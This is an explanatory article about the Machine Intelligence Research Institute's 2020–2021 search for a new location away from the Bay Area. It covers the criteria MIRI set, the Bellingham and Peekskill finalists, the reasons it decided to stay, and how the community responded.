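# MIRI's consideration of leaving the Bay Area, 2020–2021

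## Why did MIRI think of leaving Berkeley?

In December 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced that it was considering leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. By May 2021 its staff had narrowed the search to a few towns, and Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee, wrote in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* that MIRI was moving "with high probability". By 28 June it had decided to stay.

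MIRI works on the risk that AI systems smarter than people will cause human extinction. In 2020 it did so mainly through research on alignment, the problem of building AI with the goals its makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to speed AI up, and turned to the dangers a few years later. It has always been small, and in the spring of 2021 Bensinger counted about 18 researchers and 10 other staff.

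### How MIRI came to Berkeley

The institute moved to the Bay Area in February 2005, according to *The SF Bay Area*, a reference page on the region's place in the movement. Tyler Emerson was then its executive director, and during his tenure the institute also started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of AI, and gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It renamed itself MIRI in 2013 and that June took the third floor of a building in downtown Berkeley, which it shared with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a sister organisation that teaches reasoning skills in workshops. MIRI (2013) said it chose the location because the University of California campus was two blocks away, with what it described as the world's top-ranked department in mathematical logic, and because it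 and CFAR could lend each other space and mix their communities.

Other organisations also moved to the Bay Area, and people followed them. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, finished its move from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours arrived in 2016 but left for Britain three years later. In 2017, CFAR reported that moving to the Bay Area because of CFAR was among the strongest predictors of an increase in a participant's "expected impact". That measure favoured the Bay Area, since CFAR was judging its own alumni and valued the kind of work available in Berkeley.

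Some of this growth weakened communities in other cities. *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* describes a thriving group in Seattle that ran into trouble once AI safety "went mainstream" and money flowed to the Berkeley institutions. *Location Discussion Takeaways*, a post from November 2020, estimates that at least 400 members of the rationalist community (the people connected through the forum LessWrong and related groups) lived in the Bay Area just before the pandemic. So MIRI had helped to build the community it was now thinking of leaving, and most of its employees' friends lived in the area.

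### The old complaints

Malo Bourgon wrote the year-end strategy update, published on 21 December 2020, that publicly explained why MIRI was considering a move (MIRI, 2020). He had been MIRI's second-in-command since March 2016, when it announced his appointment as chief operating officer (MIRI, 2016). The update makes two closely related arguments that rest on different evidence.

Bourgon wrote that MIRI staff had been weighing a move "for several years". He listed their considerations in a single sentence: the housing crisis and "other governance failures", the good and bad sides of the local culture, and "tail risks", meaning unlikely events with very bad consequences.

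Bensinger had already said more in the autumn, in a comment under *The rationalist community’s location problem*, a post that asked whether the whole community should leave Berkeley. MIRI was "very seriously considering" a move, he wrote, most likely to Canada and otherwise to another part of the United States. The first candidates were the area around Toronto, New Hampshire and some other places in the American northeast, and he warned that the list might look different within a week or two. He also listed what people at MIRI were talking about:

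- the quality of government, the cost of living, the upkeep of infrastructure, air quality, and whether the electricity and internet stayed on;
- the chance of things "suddenly getting much worse", with nuclear attack and a sudden change in how acceptable people find violence as his examples;
- culture, on the theory that people copy the habits of those around them, which can make it easier or harder to be patient, ambitious or intellectually experimental;
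- the ease of immigration, hiring and visits;
- weather and hours of daylight;
- the pros and cons of living near dense cities and technology centres.

Against these stood the cost of moving, which he called "much larger" for an organisation with so many friends and colleagues close by.

Many people might have these reasons for leaving the Bay Area. Some don't clearly favour leaving, since a big technology centre is expensive but is also where the programmers are. MIRI had also lived with most of them for years without moving, so they had not been enough to outweigh the disruption of relocating everyone. Something else has to explain why the question became urgent in 2020.

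### A year in the country

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, MIRI moved most of its operations to more rural areas and shifted towards remote work. A number of researchers formed groups that quarantined together and lived and worked in the same fairly rural place. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, later credited Bourgon with "acquiring a rural residence for all staff who wanted to avoid cities", in the announcement of Bourgon's appointment as chief executive.

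Many of the researchers in these groups reported "surprisingly large benefits". Bourgon wrote that coordination and research "felt faster at a meta-level", meaning that the gain was in how the group decided what to work on. Researchers learned sooner whether something they tried was any good. They put more effort into experiments that would settle a disagreement or a decision, and changed course more often as a result. Bourgon did not claim that they were proving more theorems or finishing more papers.

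He compared the experience with research retreats. People at MIRI had noticed that small gatherings of alignment researchers, or of effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), seemed to lead to an unusual number of productive conversations. A number of the researchers thought the new arrangement had "a lot of this quality", and MIRI hoped to build a workplace that had some of it every day.

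The obvious problem with this hope is that a retreat is short and new. People arrive rested, put their other duties aside for a few days and try to make the most of the time. Bourgon granted that much of the energy "presumably" came from novelty and the fixed end date, but he suspected that there was more to it. The live-work groups give that suspicion some support, because by December they could have been running for up to nine months, and few things feel novel for that long. But he did not say whether the effect had lasted through the year, which is what anyone planning a permanent retreat would most need to know.

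The pandemic also made it easier to leave. Normally an organisation that wants to move has to persuade a few dozen people to give up homes, schools and friends at once. In 2020 many of MIRI's staff had already left Berkeley and the office there was out of use, so their choice was where to settle next. Bensinger had put the difficulty of coordinating a move "during normal times" on his list for the same reason. This is a sensible argument about when to move, but it has no bearing on whether a better place existed.

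The temporary arrangements raised MIRI's spending. Bourgon had forecast $6.4 million to $7.4 million for 2020, with $6.8 million as his best guess, but he now expected the total to be slightly above $7.4 million. He attributed most of the overshoot, a little more than $600,000 or about 9 per cent above his best guess, to relocating staff and taking precautions against the virus. He did not separate the two, so his figure does not show what the rural experiment alone cost, let alone what a permanent move would cost. MIRI was not pressed for money, since Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had given it $4.38 million that year, and it held no winter fundraiser.

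### How good was the evidence?

The reports of better work came from the people doing it. Bourgon was careful to attribute them to "many" or "a number of" people rather than everyone, but he gave no measure of output and did not report what the remaining researchers thought. MIRI did not set up a similar team in Berkeley for comparison, and could not reasonably have done so during a pandemic.

MIRI had a reason to take such reports seriously. Bourgon wrote that a "particularly large factor" in the decision was whether researchers expected a place and its living arrangements to feel good and comfortable, because MIRI expected comfort to improve research. If that is right, a researcher who says "I think better here" is giving some evidence that the place is good for their work. Researchers doing abstract work probably know something about when they concentrate well, but they are less able to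 tell why, and the reason matters a great deal when the proposed remedy is to move an entire organisation.

Too much changed at once in 2020 for anyone to identify why the researchers began to have more frequent and more searching conversations about what to do next. They had left a city, moved in with their colleagues, lost most of their other social life, stopped commuting to an office, and begun to doubt their main research programme. Any of these changes could have been the cause.

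Two of the changes matter most here, and Bourgon describes them together. Researchers were living in a "quieter, lower-density area" and "together with a number of other researchers". Only the quieter area is a reason to leave Berkeley, since researchers could live together there by renting a large house, as plenty of rationalists already did. If living together accounted for most of the benefit, MIRI could have kept that benefit without moving.

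The experience of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, suggests that being together can help researchers a lot. During the pandemic it brought its postdoctoral fellows together for a retreat, with quarantine beforehand and tests where necessary. One fellow, Bhatt, had seen a hunger among them for what sociologists call "collective effervescence", the energy of a group in a state of flow together. "That's a lot harder remotely," Bhatt said. This is another participant's impression and proves little by itself. Bhatt was also comparing life in the group with life on video calls, whereas MIRI needed to compare the country with the city. But for a MIRI researcher in 2020, the realistic alternative to the rural house was also, much of the time, working from home with the office shut, so almost any shared house might have looked good by comparison.

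Outsiders could not check the results because MIRI kept most of its research private by default, and Bourgon cautioned that its published work was not representative. The public work from 2020 included Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way of describing agents and their surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where every hypothesis the reasoner can consider may be false. Bourgon did not connect either of them with the live-work groups.

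### The research MIRI gave up

He did connect one result with the new setting. MIRI moved away from the research directions it had begun in 2017, which he called the "biggest such pivot".

Those directions had been MIRI's largest focus for several years. Most of today's AI systems are made with gradient descent, a training method that repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and that leaves even the developers unsure how the finished system works. Soares and his colleagues wanted a different foundation for powerful AI, so that people would understand it well enough to align it. In the December update, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not say whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Some staff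 left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work, since some people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. MIRI told its newsletter readers that it was "scaling back" the research and looking for new approaches.

This was arguably a gain. Soares believed that alignment researchers had to succeed before artificial general intelligence arrived, and that a project moving too slowly to meet that deadline should make way for one with a real chance. On that view, a setting that helps people recognise a doomed programme sooner keeps them from losing more years to it. Researchers are often slow to abandon work they have put years into. If living together in a quiet place made it easier to ask whether the work was worth doing, that was useful, even though it left nothing to publish.

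But one would expect to see the same thing if the setting had made no difference. MIRI had already said in December 2019, before anybody moved to the country, that it was disappointed with the concrete results so far. Three years is also a natural time to take stock of a research programme. Soares attributed his loss of hope to the slow pace of the work and the difficulty of the problem, and he did not mention where anyone was living. A small group isolated together for months could also have talked itself into pessimism, though nothing in the record shows that this happened.

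The second reading seems safer. Dropping a bad idea quickly shows good judgement only if the same group would have kept a good one, and a single abandoned programme can't establish that. A record of the smaller changes of course that Bourgon mentioned, and of how they turned out, would have helped, but MIRI did not publish one. It also had no successor to the programme yet. In December 2020 its leaders were, in Soares's words, "in a state of regrouping". The possibilities they listed included housing several different lines of research at once, committing to a single new approach after a period of exploration, and continuing parts of the old work in another form. These would have required different numbers, and perhaps different kinds, of people, which made it hard to say what sort of place MIRI would need.

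## What was MIRI looking for, and why did it stay?

By the spring of 2021 MIRI still had no replacement for its 2017 research directions, but it had worked out in some detail where it wanted to be while it looked for one. Bensinger described what it wanted on 8 May in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion*. MIRI expected to move, and he thought there was a good chance of a decision within six weeks. He asked readers for their views on the leading candidates and for suggestions of other towns, and asked them to send leads on properties for sale privately. Most of the work behind the post came from Alex Vermeer, who was collecting the property leads, and Blake Borgeson, a MIRI board member who led the relocation process.

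### A campus near a small city

Bensinger sorted MIRI's criteria into three overlapping groups and gave the most weight to finding a place where researchers could "think unusually clearly and well".

Bensinger looked for somewhere secluded, safe and close to nature, where researchers could go on peaceful walks to think and talk. He thought MIRI's staff might absorb the attitudes of their neighbours, and he was wary of places where people would press them to believe that trying to save the world is silly, or that those in charge have everything under control. He also hoped the place would still feel safe and free of distraction if American politics or Twitter suddenly became much more chaotic.

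The second group of criteria concerned daily life. The town had to be walkable, fun, safe and affordable, with a relaxed culture friendly to LGBTQ people and little risk of riots or political violence. MIRI also wanted taxes that were not high or likely to rise sharply, and governments at every level that were very unlikely to turn strongly against technologists, even ten years later.

The third group of criteria concerned the people staff would have around them. Staff members' partners needed good jobs in the area. MIRI wanted to befriend local people and recruit some of them as researchers. Colleagues had to be able to visit easily, which favoured places that were close to the Bay Area and had a major airport.

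For these reasons, MIRI wanted a campus with one or more buildings on quiet land, and the space and legal right to build more. It wanted at least 20 acres (about 8 hectares), ideally 50 or more, and researchers had to be able to start work there after less than six months of preparation. Most staff would probably live in the nearby town at first, perhaps with a second office there, and more could move to the campus as it grew. Since even 20 acres is a lot of land for 28 people, the plan made sense only if MIRI expected to stay for many years and probably to grow.

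### Why so few properties qualified

The campus had to be far enough from any city to be "maximally calm, quiet, and close to nature", but close enough to one for food delivery, ride-hailing and plenty of restaurants. Those services exist where many people live close together, which also makes land scarce and streets noisy. Bensinger reported that the best places MIRI had found were often on the outskirts of pleasant, walkable college towns or cities of 50,000 to 100,000 people.

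That was a sensible compromise between quiet and convenience, but it made the third group of criteria harder to meet. Although a town of that size can have good restaurants a short drive from a forest, it is much less likely to have a major airport or many jobs in the field where a researcher's partner works.

Bensinger's post gave an example of how quickly the conditions add up. He wrote that "a very short list" remains after a search for parts of the United States that are quiet, close to nature, walkable, not extremely conservative, not too thinly populated, and not very hot or at very high elevation, and that also have ride-hailing, permissive zoning, low crime, and a campus-like property on the market.

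Simple arithmetic supports his point. If half of all American towns passed each of these ten tests, and passing one had no bearing on the others, about one town in a thousand would pass all ten. The tests are not actually independent, since a walkable town is more likely to have ride-hailing and a quiet one is less likely to. But surely far fewer than half of towns would pass the last test, because few have a suitable estate for sale in any given month.

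MIRI ran into this problem in Madison, Wisconsin. It had heard good things about the city and looked for a property nearby, but everything it found on the market was falling apart or otherwise unsuitable. Bensinger described the availability of a campus as the biggest constraint on the search. A town that did well on everything else could still drop out if no suitable property was for sale at the time.

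The search had taken hundreds of hours and produced a list of 30 relatively promising parts of the United States. The list included Bend and Eugene in Oregon, Portland in Maine, and college towns such as Ann Arbor, Boulder and Blacksburg. Canada had been MIRI's most likely destination the previous autumn, but by now Bensinger was only "still interested" in suggestions there. He explained that MIRI would prefer a foreign country with a high but stable tax rate to one with a low rate whose politics might turn against MIRI.

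### Bellingham and Peekskill

Two of the 30 areas had a property that MIRI thought would make a good campus. One was near Bellingham, on the coast of Washington State just south of the Canadian border, and the other near Peekskill, on the Hudson River north of New York City.

| | Bellingham, Washington | Peekskill, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Population | About 90,000 | About 24,000 |
| Large cities | Seattle, 80–120 minutes by car; Vancouver, 65–165 minutes, depending on traffic and the border | New York City, 60–120 minutes by car or 65–75 minutes by train |
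| Housing | About 0.4 times Berkeley's price per square foot | Cheaper than the Bay Area |
| Climate | Mild all year; very cloudy, with wet, dark winters | Real seasons, with much colder winters and much hotter summers than Bellingham |
| Known drawbacks | Isolation; few jobs outside the service industry; small airport with no international flights | Lyme disease; higher state taxes; fewer restaurants and hobbies; only a small airport nearby |

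Bellingham was a better town to live in than Peekskill. Bensinger found it youthful and lively, with more restaurants, grocery stores and climbing gyms, and direct flights several times a week to Oakland, next door to Berkeley. The property was in a quiet, wet forest full of walking trails. He worried about the lack of sunshine. His figures, which he warned vary a lot by source, gave Bellingham about 35 per cent of its possible hours of sunshine, compared with 38 per cent in Seattle and 52 per cent in Ann Arbor.

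Peekskill was near New York, and MIRI was "a lot more interested" in being near New York than near Seattle or Vancouver. Bensinger could imagine a chain of rationalist communities along the Hudson Valley railway, which would let people choose anything from very rural to very urban life. Borgeson liked New York's room for many cultures at once and the people he had met around Peekskill. The campus options there also needed less construction. The one MIRI was considering adjoined forested hills and was a couple of miles' walk from the Appalachian Trail.

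One drawback of the woods was Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that people catch from tick bites. Some report symptoms long afterwards. Bensinger cited an article saying that the Hudson Valley had both the most ticks in New York State and the largest share carrying the disease. He asked readers how common the illness was around Peekskill, how bad the lasting symptoms were, whether one could clear an area of ticks, and when a vaccine might arrive. He also asked how many "microLymes", presumably millionths of a case, a beard would add.

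So both finalists fell short on the quality MIRI cared about most. It wanted researchers to think on long walks in the woods, but the woods around Peekskill might make them ill, and winters around Bellingham are dark and wet. Neither flaw ruled out a town by itself, since people live happily in both places, but MIRI was proposing to uproot its staff for an unusually good environment, and an average one would not have justified the move.

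### If there was no campus

MIRI was also drawn to the parts of New Hampshire nearest Boston, the Austin area in Texas, and Reno, Nevada, but had not found a suitable property in any of them. According to the post, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought New Hampshire and Austin were probably the two best places in the United States for their effect on how MIRI's people would think.

Bensinger thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that MIRI would move to Peekskill, Bellingham or somewhere similar. Otherwise, he expected it to largely give up the campus and take one or more office buildings in a city like Reno, which he described as "not nature-y or lush" but still relaxed enough for thinking while walking. MIRI would then have lost the quiet countryside, the one part of the 2020 experiment that Berkeley could not offer.

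The two halves of his estimate add up to 100 per cent and leave no chance of staying in Berkeley, so he presumably meant them as odds given that MIRI moved. In April, Scott Alexander, a blogger close to the rationalist community, gave a 60 per cent chance in *Mantic Monday* (2021) that a major rationalist organisation would leave the Bay Area that year. He withheld his forecasts about MIRI at the time but later published them in *Grading My 2021 Predictions*: 20 per cent for Washington State, 20 per cent for New England and 20 per cent for anywhere else. These imply a 40 per cent chance that MIRI would not move in 2021.

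### The decision to stay

On 28 June, just over seven weeks after the post appeared, Borgeson announced in a comment that MIRI had decided not to leave the Bay Area "unless a new impetus comes along". Bensinger added the comment to the top of his post.

MIRI stayed mainly because it had become less certain about its overall strategy since the December update, Borgeson wrote. It did not want to pay a large up-front cost based on a prediction about what it would look like "2 or 5 years from now". Separately, and "in the background", the two finalists had come to look worse. Bellingham seemed likely to leave MIRI more isolated than it wanted, and the dark winters had become a bigger concern. The area around Peekskill had some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country, and when MIRI ended the search, it was still investigating whether the risk of disability was high enough to rule the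 area out.

Uncertainty about strategy may not have been the main reason MIRI stopped its search. MIRI had announced in December that its 2017 research directions had failed, but it kept looking at properties for another six months despite the uncertainty. It stopped in June, just after readers had spent several weeks pointing out problems with both finalists.

But Borgeson's account fits what MIRI did better than the alternative. Ticks were a drawback of Peekskill and dark winters of Bellingham, and neither is a reason to reject Austin or southern New Hampshire. If the finalists' drawbacks had decided the matter, MIRI would naturally have kept looking or fallen back on ordinary offices, which Bensinger had given even odds. Instead it dropped the whole search, and doubt about its own future is a reason that applies to every town. Borgeson also described the strategic changes as still working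 their way through the organisation. That would explain how MIRI could know in December that its main programme had failed but not see until June that it no longer knew how many people it would employ or what work they would do.

The finalists' problems probably still mattered more than "in the background" suggests. If MIRI had found a superb property at the edge of Madison, it might have been willing to rely on a less certain forecast.

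### An illustration of the reasoning

A small calculation shows how much this kind of uncertainty can matter. Its figures are an illustration and not MIRI's.

Suppose that a move costs 3 units at the start, counting money, lost working time and people who decide not to come. For the next five years, the campus brings a benefit of 1 unit a year if MIRI's work still suits it, and a loss of 1 unit a year if it does not. A move that works out is then worth 5 − 3 = 2 units, and one that does not is worth −5 − 3 = −8. If *p* is the probability that the work will suit the campus, the expected net value of moving is

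2*p* − 8(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 8.

The move is worth +1 if there is a 90 per cent chance that the work will suit the new location, 0 at 80 per cent, and −2 at 60 per cent. So the move can stop being worthwhile if MIRI becomes less sure of what it will be doing there, even if nobody thinks any worse of Bellingham or Peekskill.

The option to wait strengthens the case for staying. Suppose that after a year MIRI will know whether a campus suits its work, and will move only if it does. If the campus suits it, MIRI loses 3 units to the move and gains 4 from four years of benefits, a net gain of 1. If not, it stays and loses nothing. The expected value of waiting is therefore *p*, the probability that the campus suits MIRI. At 60 per cent that is +0.6, compared with −2 for moving at once. At 90 per cent it is +0.9, almost as good as moving at once. On these figures, MIRI should move at once only if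 it is more than about 89 per cent sure that the campus suits it.

The answer depends on the assumptions. If the benefits and losses lasted ten years instead of five, moving would break even at 65 per cent. If MIRI rented offices and the up-front cost fell to 1 unit, it would break even at 60 per cent, which makes a place like Reno look better than Borgeson's brief explanation suggests. MIRI could also limit its losses by selling an unsuitable campus early. But many of the drawbacks of moving have nothing to do with land, and staff would have left their friends behind even if MIRI had found a cheap lease in Nevada.

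### What MIRI became

Although MIRI decided to stay, Borgeson wrote that over the next 12 months it would experiment with putting less emphasis on working from its Berkeley base, and that he expected some staff to live and work elsewhere. This was an easier way to get part of what the move had promised, because someone who thought better in the country could live there without 27 colleagues having to move too.

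The doubts about strategy turned out to be justified. In the summer of 2023, two years after the decision, MIRI began shifting its focus from technical alignment research to communication and AI governance, and it published the new strategy in January 2024. Stewart (2024) explained in *April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI had become increasingly pessimistic that humanity would solve the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Bourgon became chief executive, Soares became president, and MIRI hired Gretta Duleba to manage communications and Lisa Thiergart to manage research.

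Had MIRI bought a campus in 2021, it would by then have owned a quiet retreat for researchers while its main work was shifting to persuasion. That doesn't prove staying was right, because writers need quiet too, and a site an hour by train from New York's newspapers and television studios might have suited the new work well. A forest near the Canadian border would have been worse for it. Still, Borgeson had worried about just this kind of large change in purpose, and it came within two years, at the early end of the period he named.

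MIRI's work in 2026 is very different from the work it wanted a campus for. Its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), describes the aim as informing policymakers and the public about the risks of frontier AI and the need for a global halt. MIRI's writers publish AI news and commentary every day. Its Technical Governance Team, which studies how a halt could work, has drafted a sample international treaty. MIRI has also argued for a halt in the Washington newspaper *The Hill*. In November it launched an advertising campaign about extinction risk, with plans for a film in cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York, according to *rcc's Shortform* (2026), a note on LessWrong.

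A lack of money is not keeping MIRI in Berkeley. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and to end the year with $10 million in reserve even if it raised nothing more. It then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with a successful fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled its reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

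MIRI is still based in Berkeley, but where it wants a new employee to work now depends on the job. MIRI said on its website that it planned to hire two to eight people for its communications team, who could work remotely, in Berkeley, or a mix of both. *MIRI Technical Governance Research Fellowship* describes an eight-week fellowship in early 2026 that was remote by default, with the first week together in Berkeley. MIRI prefers researchers on its governance team to work in the Berkeley office, according to its job advertisement *Technical Governance Researcher*, and the team's manager also works there, according to the vacancy *Manager (Technical Governance Team)*. For a policy adviser, who would spend much of the time briefing government offices and commenting on draft legislation, MIRI prefers someone in a Washington, DC office, according to a vacancy on a public job board.

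## How did others respond to the plan?

Claire, a MIRI employee who posts on LessWrong as mingyuan, made one of the most detailed objections to leaving. She had started the community's discussion about leaving Berkeley in September 2020. That November, six months before Bensinger named Bellingham and Peekskill, she summed up the discussion in *Location Discussion Takeaways* and argued that both the community and MIRI should stay. She wrote in a personal capacity and warned that most of her colleagues might not agree.

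### Would the community survive?

Claire thought MIRI was giving too little weight to how its departure would affect everyone else. Few people could easily follow it to Toronto or New Hampshire. She and her housemates went through all the rationalists they knew and came up with five who might join MIRI in rural New Hampshire.

Her estimate of the whole Bay Area community, at least 400 people, was rough. She counted about 30 rationalist group houses in Berkeley and 8 in San Francisco, and assumed that five people lived in each and that half the community lived in such houses. That gives 380, but she thought the true number was probably higher because the community had sold nearly 300 tickets to its 2019 winter solstice celebration. The earlier figure of five people is even less certain, because it is one household's guess about its friends, but even 50 people would have been only an eighth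 of her 400.

She also thought MIRI had selfish reasons to stay close to these people. She and Oliver Habryka, who had relaunched LessWrong, had each worked at four organisations in the movement, and she believed this was possible only in a place with so many of them. Habryka doubted that he would have relaunched the forum if he hadn't known a collaborator socially. MIRI also had close ties to nearby organisations. It shared a staff member, Anna Salamon, with CFAR, and LessWrong relied on CFAR for much of its administration.

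Claire also worried about the people who did follow MIRI. If a rural area had nothing for rationalists except MIRI, people would be "all-in or all-out", and anyone who left the job would probably have to leave their home and friends too. She quoted Adam Scholl's point that the Bay Area's many well-paid jobs give people "more lines of retreat". Employees who stand to lose their social life along with their salary have a strong reason to keep doubts private, which would be bad for an institute that wanted its researchers to think unusually clearly. One commenter replied that Berkeley already felt all-in, because its politics meant they could talk freely only with rationalists. Another had found alternatives there among students, programmers and startup founders.

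Habryka suspected that the community basically would not exist without its Berkeley hub. Claire was unsure, since local groups elsewhere might have been stronger if Berkeley had not drawn people away. A commenter who had laid the groundwork for LessWrong's revival while living in Austin was more doubtful. This commenter argued that the community had mostly survived quarantine, so it would probably survive MIRI's departure too, with OpenAI and probably Open Philanthropy staying. The same commenter thought MIRI would more likely than not stay, and worried more that the Bay Area would slowly get worse after everyone had missed the chance to leave together. Another commenter thought that trying to move the whole community would set it back about five years.

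The doubters are more convincing about MIRI alone, because its 28 employees were about 7 per cent of Claire's figure of 400. Her argument is stronger if CFAR and LessWrong would have had to follow MIRI, and she called moving those two away from the community "obviously wrong".

Claire also disputed the fears behind the plan. She thought widespread political violence in the United States was very unlikely, and she did not see why rural areas, with their own political divisions and many guns, would be much safer. She thought a car and a passport would be enough if things looked bad. In her view, only a nuclear attack would be a reason to avoid every city, and she thought that was even less likely, though a commenter pointed to past close calls.

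Claire advised staying in the Bay Area. Researchers who wanted quiet could move to a suburb such as Moraga, within commuting distance of everyone else. If California became too hostile or too smoky, she would choose the Boston area, and if the whole country did, she would choose Oxford. She disliked living in the Bay Area more than most rationalists did, and would have moved the whole community to Oxford if she could have done it by magic. Her advice is more credible because it went against her own preference.

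MIRI did not publish a direct reply. The closest was Bensinger's remark in May that MIRI had no "settled view" on what size or kind of local rationalist community would be ideal. He later guessed that between 10 and 50 people, a total that could include partners and friends, might live on the campus after a couple of years, which would be a small group compared with the circle Claire described.

### Who would take the job?

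In May 2021, an Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, commented on *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* that Bellingham and Peekskill both seemed too far from major cities. The employee wrote that the distance could seriously hurt MIRI's ability to hire good people, "arguably the most important thing MIRI needs to be able to do". According to a follow-up comment, people with working partners would be the most likely to turn MIRI down, because couples can more easily find two suitable jobs in a large city, though remote work might be making this less of a problem.

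The previous autumn, a commenter on Claire's first post had made a similar case for staying. The commenter argued that MIRI could more easily persuade a top programmer to move to the Bay Area, if it paid enough to cover housing, than to Montevideo, Blackpool or even Phoenix.

Shekinah Alegra Schell, a student at Bellingham's university with a partner in AI safety research, loved the town and wanted MIRI to come. But she confirmed that jobs for partners and friends "could be quite challenging" to find, and wrote that many residents gave up better careers to stay. Her evidence is more persuasive because it counted against the move she hoped for.

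Some people saw an opportunity in small towns. A resident of Fort Collins, Colorado, pointed out that the local university had a decent computer science department but the town had few interesting jobs, so MIRI could hire graduates who did not want to leave. One reader outside the United States had long considered moving to the Bay Area but had held back over housing and immigration, and liked both finalists. These are real advantages, but MIRI was looking for a few people with unusual abilities, so a pleasant town with little competition for workers would help only if some of those people already lived there or would move there.

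Bensinger had an answer for each of the two finalists, Bellingham and Peekskill. If MIRI moved to Bellingham, he imagined it organising a trip to Seattle or Vancouver every week or two, and meetups at the big universities once or twice a year. This would not help anyone's spouse find a job in Bellingham. If MIRI moved near Peekskill, he could picture some staff living and working in New York City, though MIRI would first try to have as many as possible work near the campus.

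Another commenter accepted that a move to the country might be justified despite the harm to recruitment and the community, but complained that MIRI's official explanations "quite underdiscussed" the downsides. The complaint was fair, because although Bensinger's post listed partners' jobs and potential hires among its criteria, it did not discuss how many good candidates MIRI might lose.

### The case for going

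Some supporters of the plan gave reasons that went beyond scenery. One described Bellingham's partial isolation, in one of the most beautiful parts of the country, as "highly conducive to focused thought". The same person warned that a research institute in the woods suits "a very particular move" and leaves less flexibility if the situation turns out differently. This warning came closer than anything else readers wrote to the main reason Borgeson later gave for staying.

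Another commenter argued that living with more space changes what people try to do. Someone with a few acres who wants to build a trebuchet can buy supplies and start, but in the middle of San Francisco the same person would need permits and the agreement of many neighbours, and would probably drop the idea. The commenter thought that people in dense places learn over time to ask for permission first, and gave a home-made Covid vaccine as an example of a project that low density encourages. The explanation is plausible, but the commenter admitted to having made it up from personal experience of both kinds of place. The commenter also expected southern New Hampshire, Bellingham and even Reno to be "pretty boring" without a rationalist community.

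The supporters disagreed about culture. A New Yorker who had spent two years near Seattle guessed that Seattle had a 30 per cent chance of falling within ten years into the sort of self-reinforcing groupthink they saw in San Francisco. They put the risk for New York below 1 per cent because of its size and many separate cultures. At least two readers, one of them an admirer of New York, thought that figure too low. A former lifelong New Yorker now living in New Hampshire predicted a decade or two of decline for New York and praised New Hampshire's low taxes, tolerance and unlocked front doors. Bensinger told another New Hampshire enthusiast that MIRI had already visited the south of the state and might go back.

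Most of this advice came from people recommending the place where they lived or wanted to live. Under Claire's November post, a commenter had already noticed a bias towards "My Favorite City", in which people imagine everything they value moving there with them. When an Austin enthusiast estimated how many residents minded the summer heat, Bensinger replied that those who mind it most have probably left. Criticism from a resident therefore deserves more weight than praise. One person who worked in Boulder, Colorado, begged MIRI in capital letters not to come.

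### What the locals knew

Readers were most useful when they corrected details. Bensinger had said Peekskill was 65 to 75 minutes from New York by train, but a former resident of upstate New York pointed out that this was only the time to Grand Central station. Getting to a friend's flat or a restaurant would take at least an hour and a half, perhaps two and a half, and evenings would have to end in time for the last train. Others who had lived at a similar distance agreed. Defenders of Peekskill replied that MIRI staff would travel against the rush hour, and Bensinger suggested staying in a hotel on Saturdays, which a colleague had priced at about $1,000 a month.

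The comments about Bellingham's winters were more serious. Former residents of the region described months with hardly any sun and sunset at around half past four from mid-November to mid-January. They warned anyone prone to seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter, to stay away, though at least one reader felt better under cloud. One person who expected to move with MIRI had severe symptoms and saw a 40 per cent chance of giving up on the whole plan within a year or two if MIRI settled near Seattle. This person had kept quiet to avoid complicating the decision. MIRI learned this from a public comment thread after hundreds of hours of searching, which suggests that it had not yet found out everything it needed to know from the people it hoped to take along.

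Within a day of Bensinger's questions, one reader wrote a separate post about the incidence of Lyme disease around Peekskill. An experienced hiker was surprised that ticks had taken up so much of the discussion, and recommended wearing long sleeves, using repellent and checking for ticks after every walk. Another reader had found more ticks in the Bay Area than in Connecticut and Rhode Island, but added that the ones carrying Lyme are smaller and easier to miss.

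One commenter wrote that Texas was about to ban most abortions after six weeks and would probably ban nearly all of them if the Supreme Court allowed it, which would rule out Austin for the commenter and their fiancée. Another reader agreed. Somebody asked whether rationalists could travel to another state for an abortion. Someone replied that they usually could, but not in a medical emergency late in pregnancy, when they would depend on local doctors with little experience of the procedure. The Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, about a year after MIRI ended its search.

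MIRI checked some of these points as readers raised them. When one asked about tsunamis, Bensinger passed on a quick estimate of a 3 per cent chance of a major earthquake near Bellingham every ten years, and said that the campus was well above sea level and some miles inland. Another reader cited published estimates of 7.4 to 41 per cent over fifty years. MIRI's figure is equivalent to about 14 per cent over fifty years, which is within that range. Bensinger also removed a mosquito map from his post because it covered only two species.

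### An hour from Berkeley

One commenter proposed a campus in rural California, an hour from the city, where MIRI could develop its own culture and people could keep their existing friends. Around Orinda, in the hills east of Berkeley, plots of 16 to 30 acres were on sale for about $1 million and advertised as offering freedom to build. The commenter feared that without such friends nearby, MIRI would become "very insular" as the staff who most valued outside relationships gradually left. The commenter admitted to having deep roots in the Bay Area and saw wildfire as the big drawback.

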